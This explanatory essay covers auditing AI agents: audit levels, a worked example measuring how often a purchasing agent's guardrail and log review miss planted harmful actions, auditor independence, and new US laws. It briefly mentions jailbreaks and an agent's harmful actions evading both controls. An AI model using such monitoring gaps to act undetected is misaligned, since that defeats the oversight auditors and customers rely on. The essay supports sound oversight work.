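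System-level audits can't measure the underlying risk. Gomez and colleagues give the example of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions. An audit can show whether the company would detect and contain a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed. An auditor could therefore confirm that the log is complete and that staff answer every alert, but she would need a model-level test to learn whether the guardrail misses 17% or 70% of harmful actions.

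Governance-level audits are the cheapest and the easiest to pass with documentation alone. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling procedures, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

The aerospace industry has a sensible rule of testing at the level where a fault would occur. If a failure arises from how the parts work together, testing them separately isn't enough. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, looked for AI audits that examine how a system's parts interact. Of the 58 works they found, almost two-thirds proposed a new approach rather than applying an existing one. They searched in November 2024, so there may be more practical experience now, but an auditor of AI agents still has far fewer precedents than an auditor of aircraft.

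An internal team can't replace an outside auditor. Brundage and colleagues consider internal teams too close to the company to give credible assurance on their own. Gomez and colleagues accept that outsiders may see an internal audit as the company judging its own work. They favour a permanent internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists.

### Two conclusions about the purchasing agent

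Suppose an outside auditor examines the purchasing agent for January to June. She compares suppliers' records with the log and finds that the guardrail checked every confirmed order. In a random sample of 59 serious alerts, she finds that staff responded to all of them within one working day. She also plants 600 harmful actions of five types. The guardrail misses 102 of them, and the company's log review finds 51 of those.

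She could sign this conclusion:

> In our opinion, from 1 January to 30 June the guardrail checked every order that suppliers confirmed, and staff responded to at least 95% of serious alerts within one working day. In our tests of five listed types of harmful action, the guardrail missed 17% of the harmful actions (95% interval 14% to 20%). The log review found half of the actions the guardrail missed (40% to 60%). These rates apply only to the listed versions of the agent and its controls. We give no opinion on other types of harm or on how many harmful actions occurred.

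She could not sign this one:

> In our opinion, no serious harmful action by the agent went undetected from 1 January to 30 June.

The auditor's first conclusion covers orders she could check against outside records, alerts she could sample, and tests whose answers she knew. Her second covers actions that nobody found. In her tests, 51 of 600 planted harmful actions, or 8.5%, got past both controls. If the agent attempted two serious harmful actions a month for six months, and they were about as hard to catch as the planted ones, the chance that at least one of the 12 went undetected is 1 − 0.915¹², or 66%.

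For a single month, that chance would be 16%. Over a full year, the auditor gets more evidence about whether the controls operated, but the agent also has more chances to do something that both controls miss, so a conclusion that nothing got past them is less likely to be true.

The auditor could get closer to the second conclusion by limiting it to new vendors and orders above €5,000 and reading all of those. This would take about 31 hours for the six months. She would also need planted cases to measure how often she misses a problem.

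### Obstacles and proposed answers

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so a company that always uses the latest one might change its agent three times a year. Each change can invalidate the earlier tests. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate state the versions and settings it depends on, and lapse or go under review if any of them changes materially. Under their proposal, software would monitor fast-changing settings continuously, while auditors would review major releases as they happen and governance once or twice a year.

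This is a good answer, but nobody has agreed on which changes are material. It also requires more test cases. If the auditor had to divide her 600 planted cases among three versions of the guardrail, a 17% miss rate for one version would have an interval of about 12% to 23%. Keeping the original precision for each version would take 1,800 cases.

Financial auditors have rough conventions for how many deviations they can tolerate, but no standard establishes whether a guardrail that misses 17% of harmful actions is acceptable. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes a dispute in which both sides could support their conclusions because they had no agreed criterion. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, was biased against Black defendants because its rate of false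 alarms differed by race. Its developer replied that the tool met a different definition of fairness.

Vadlamani and colleagues propose that each field define measurable limits, borrowing from existing rules in areas such as finance, and that auditors continuously estimate the risk that a system is exceeding them. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should set their criteria before seeing any results and shouldn't have to accept the company's choice of tests. Until a field has such limits, an auditor should probably report the miss rate for each type of harm alongside the company's own limit, so that customers can judge whether that limit is too lax.

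An auditor who receives only the company's records may be seeing only those it chose to share. Comparing them with suppliers' records helps, as in the example. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors choose log samples at random, account for the computing power the company has used, and give employees a protected way to report omissions. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they suggest that auditors count this against it, much as financial auditors qualify an opinion or decline to give one. These measures make concealment harder, but an AAL-2 auditor still can't rule it out.

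An auditor paid by the company it audits may want to be hired again, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, disclosure of financial ties, and a limit on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. In other fields that limit is typically 10% or 15% of annual fees, which would be hard to meet with so few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues want progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them financially dependent on the companies they audit. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. They also recommend a non-profit body to oversee auditors, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The government would give final approval to the new body's standards.

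**Confidentiality.** A full log may contain customers' data and trade secrets, and a detailed list of what a guardrail misses would help attackers. The usual answer is to let auditors read sensitive material on the company's premises or on devices the company monitors, then publish a redacted report and give the full one to the board and sometimes to regulators. Software can also let auditors run tests without either side seeing the other's confidential material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. The public still has to trust auditors about whatever they redact, which makes their independence more important.

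### What current rules require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The Act covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The owner of a purchasing agent wouldn't normally qualify, but the company that trained the underlying model might. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California's nor New York's law on frontier developers requires independent audits.

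The Illinois law requires evidence that controls operated, at least by implication. A developer has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, implement it and comply with it. The auditor has to report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls in detail, which would hardly be possible from policy documents alone. But the law doesn't prescribe a sample size, a period for testing each control or a tolerable miss rate. The developer writes the framework, so a guardrail that misses 17% of harmful actions could pass if the framework allows it.

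The Act adopts several of the proposed safeguards for auditors. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may pay the auditor but may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, though the developer may require her to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

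A new California law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires a state agency to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. AB 1405 doesn't itself require any company to have an audit. The journalist Richard Ramos reports that Governor Newsom also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law.

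Under AB 1405, the auditor's report must describe whether the company "has implemented and adhered to" its internal safety standards and protocols. To assess adherence, the auditor needs evidence of what happened as well as proof that a policy exists. The report must also list any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. Auditors may not audit controls they designed or operated, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit. They must keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years, compared with the six-month minimum for logs in the EU's AI Act.

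The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 also provides for an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't give outsiders a legal right to an audit, as a statute could. A promise to hire an auditor doesn't specify whether the auditor will test controls over a period or only confirm that they exist.
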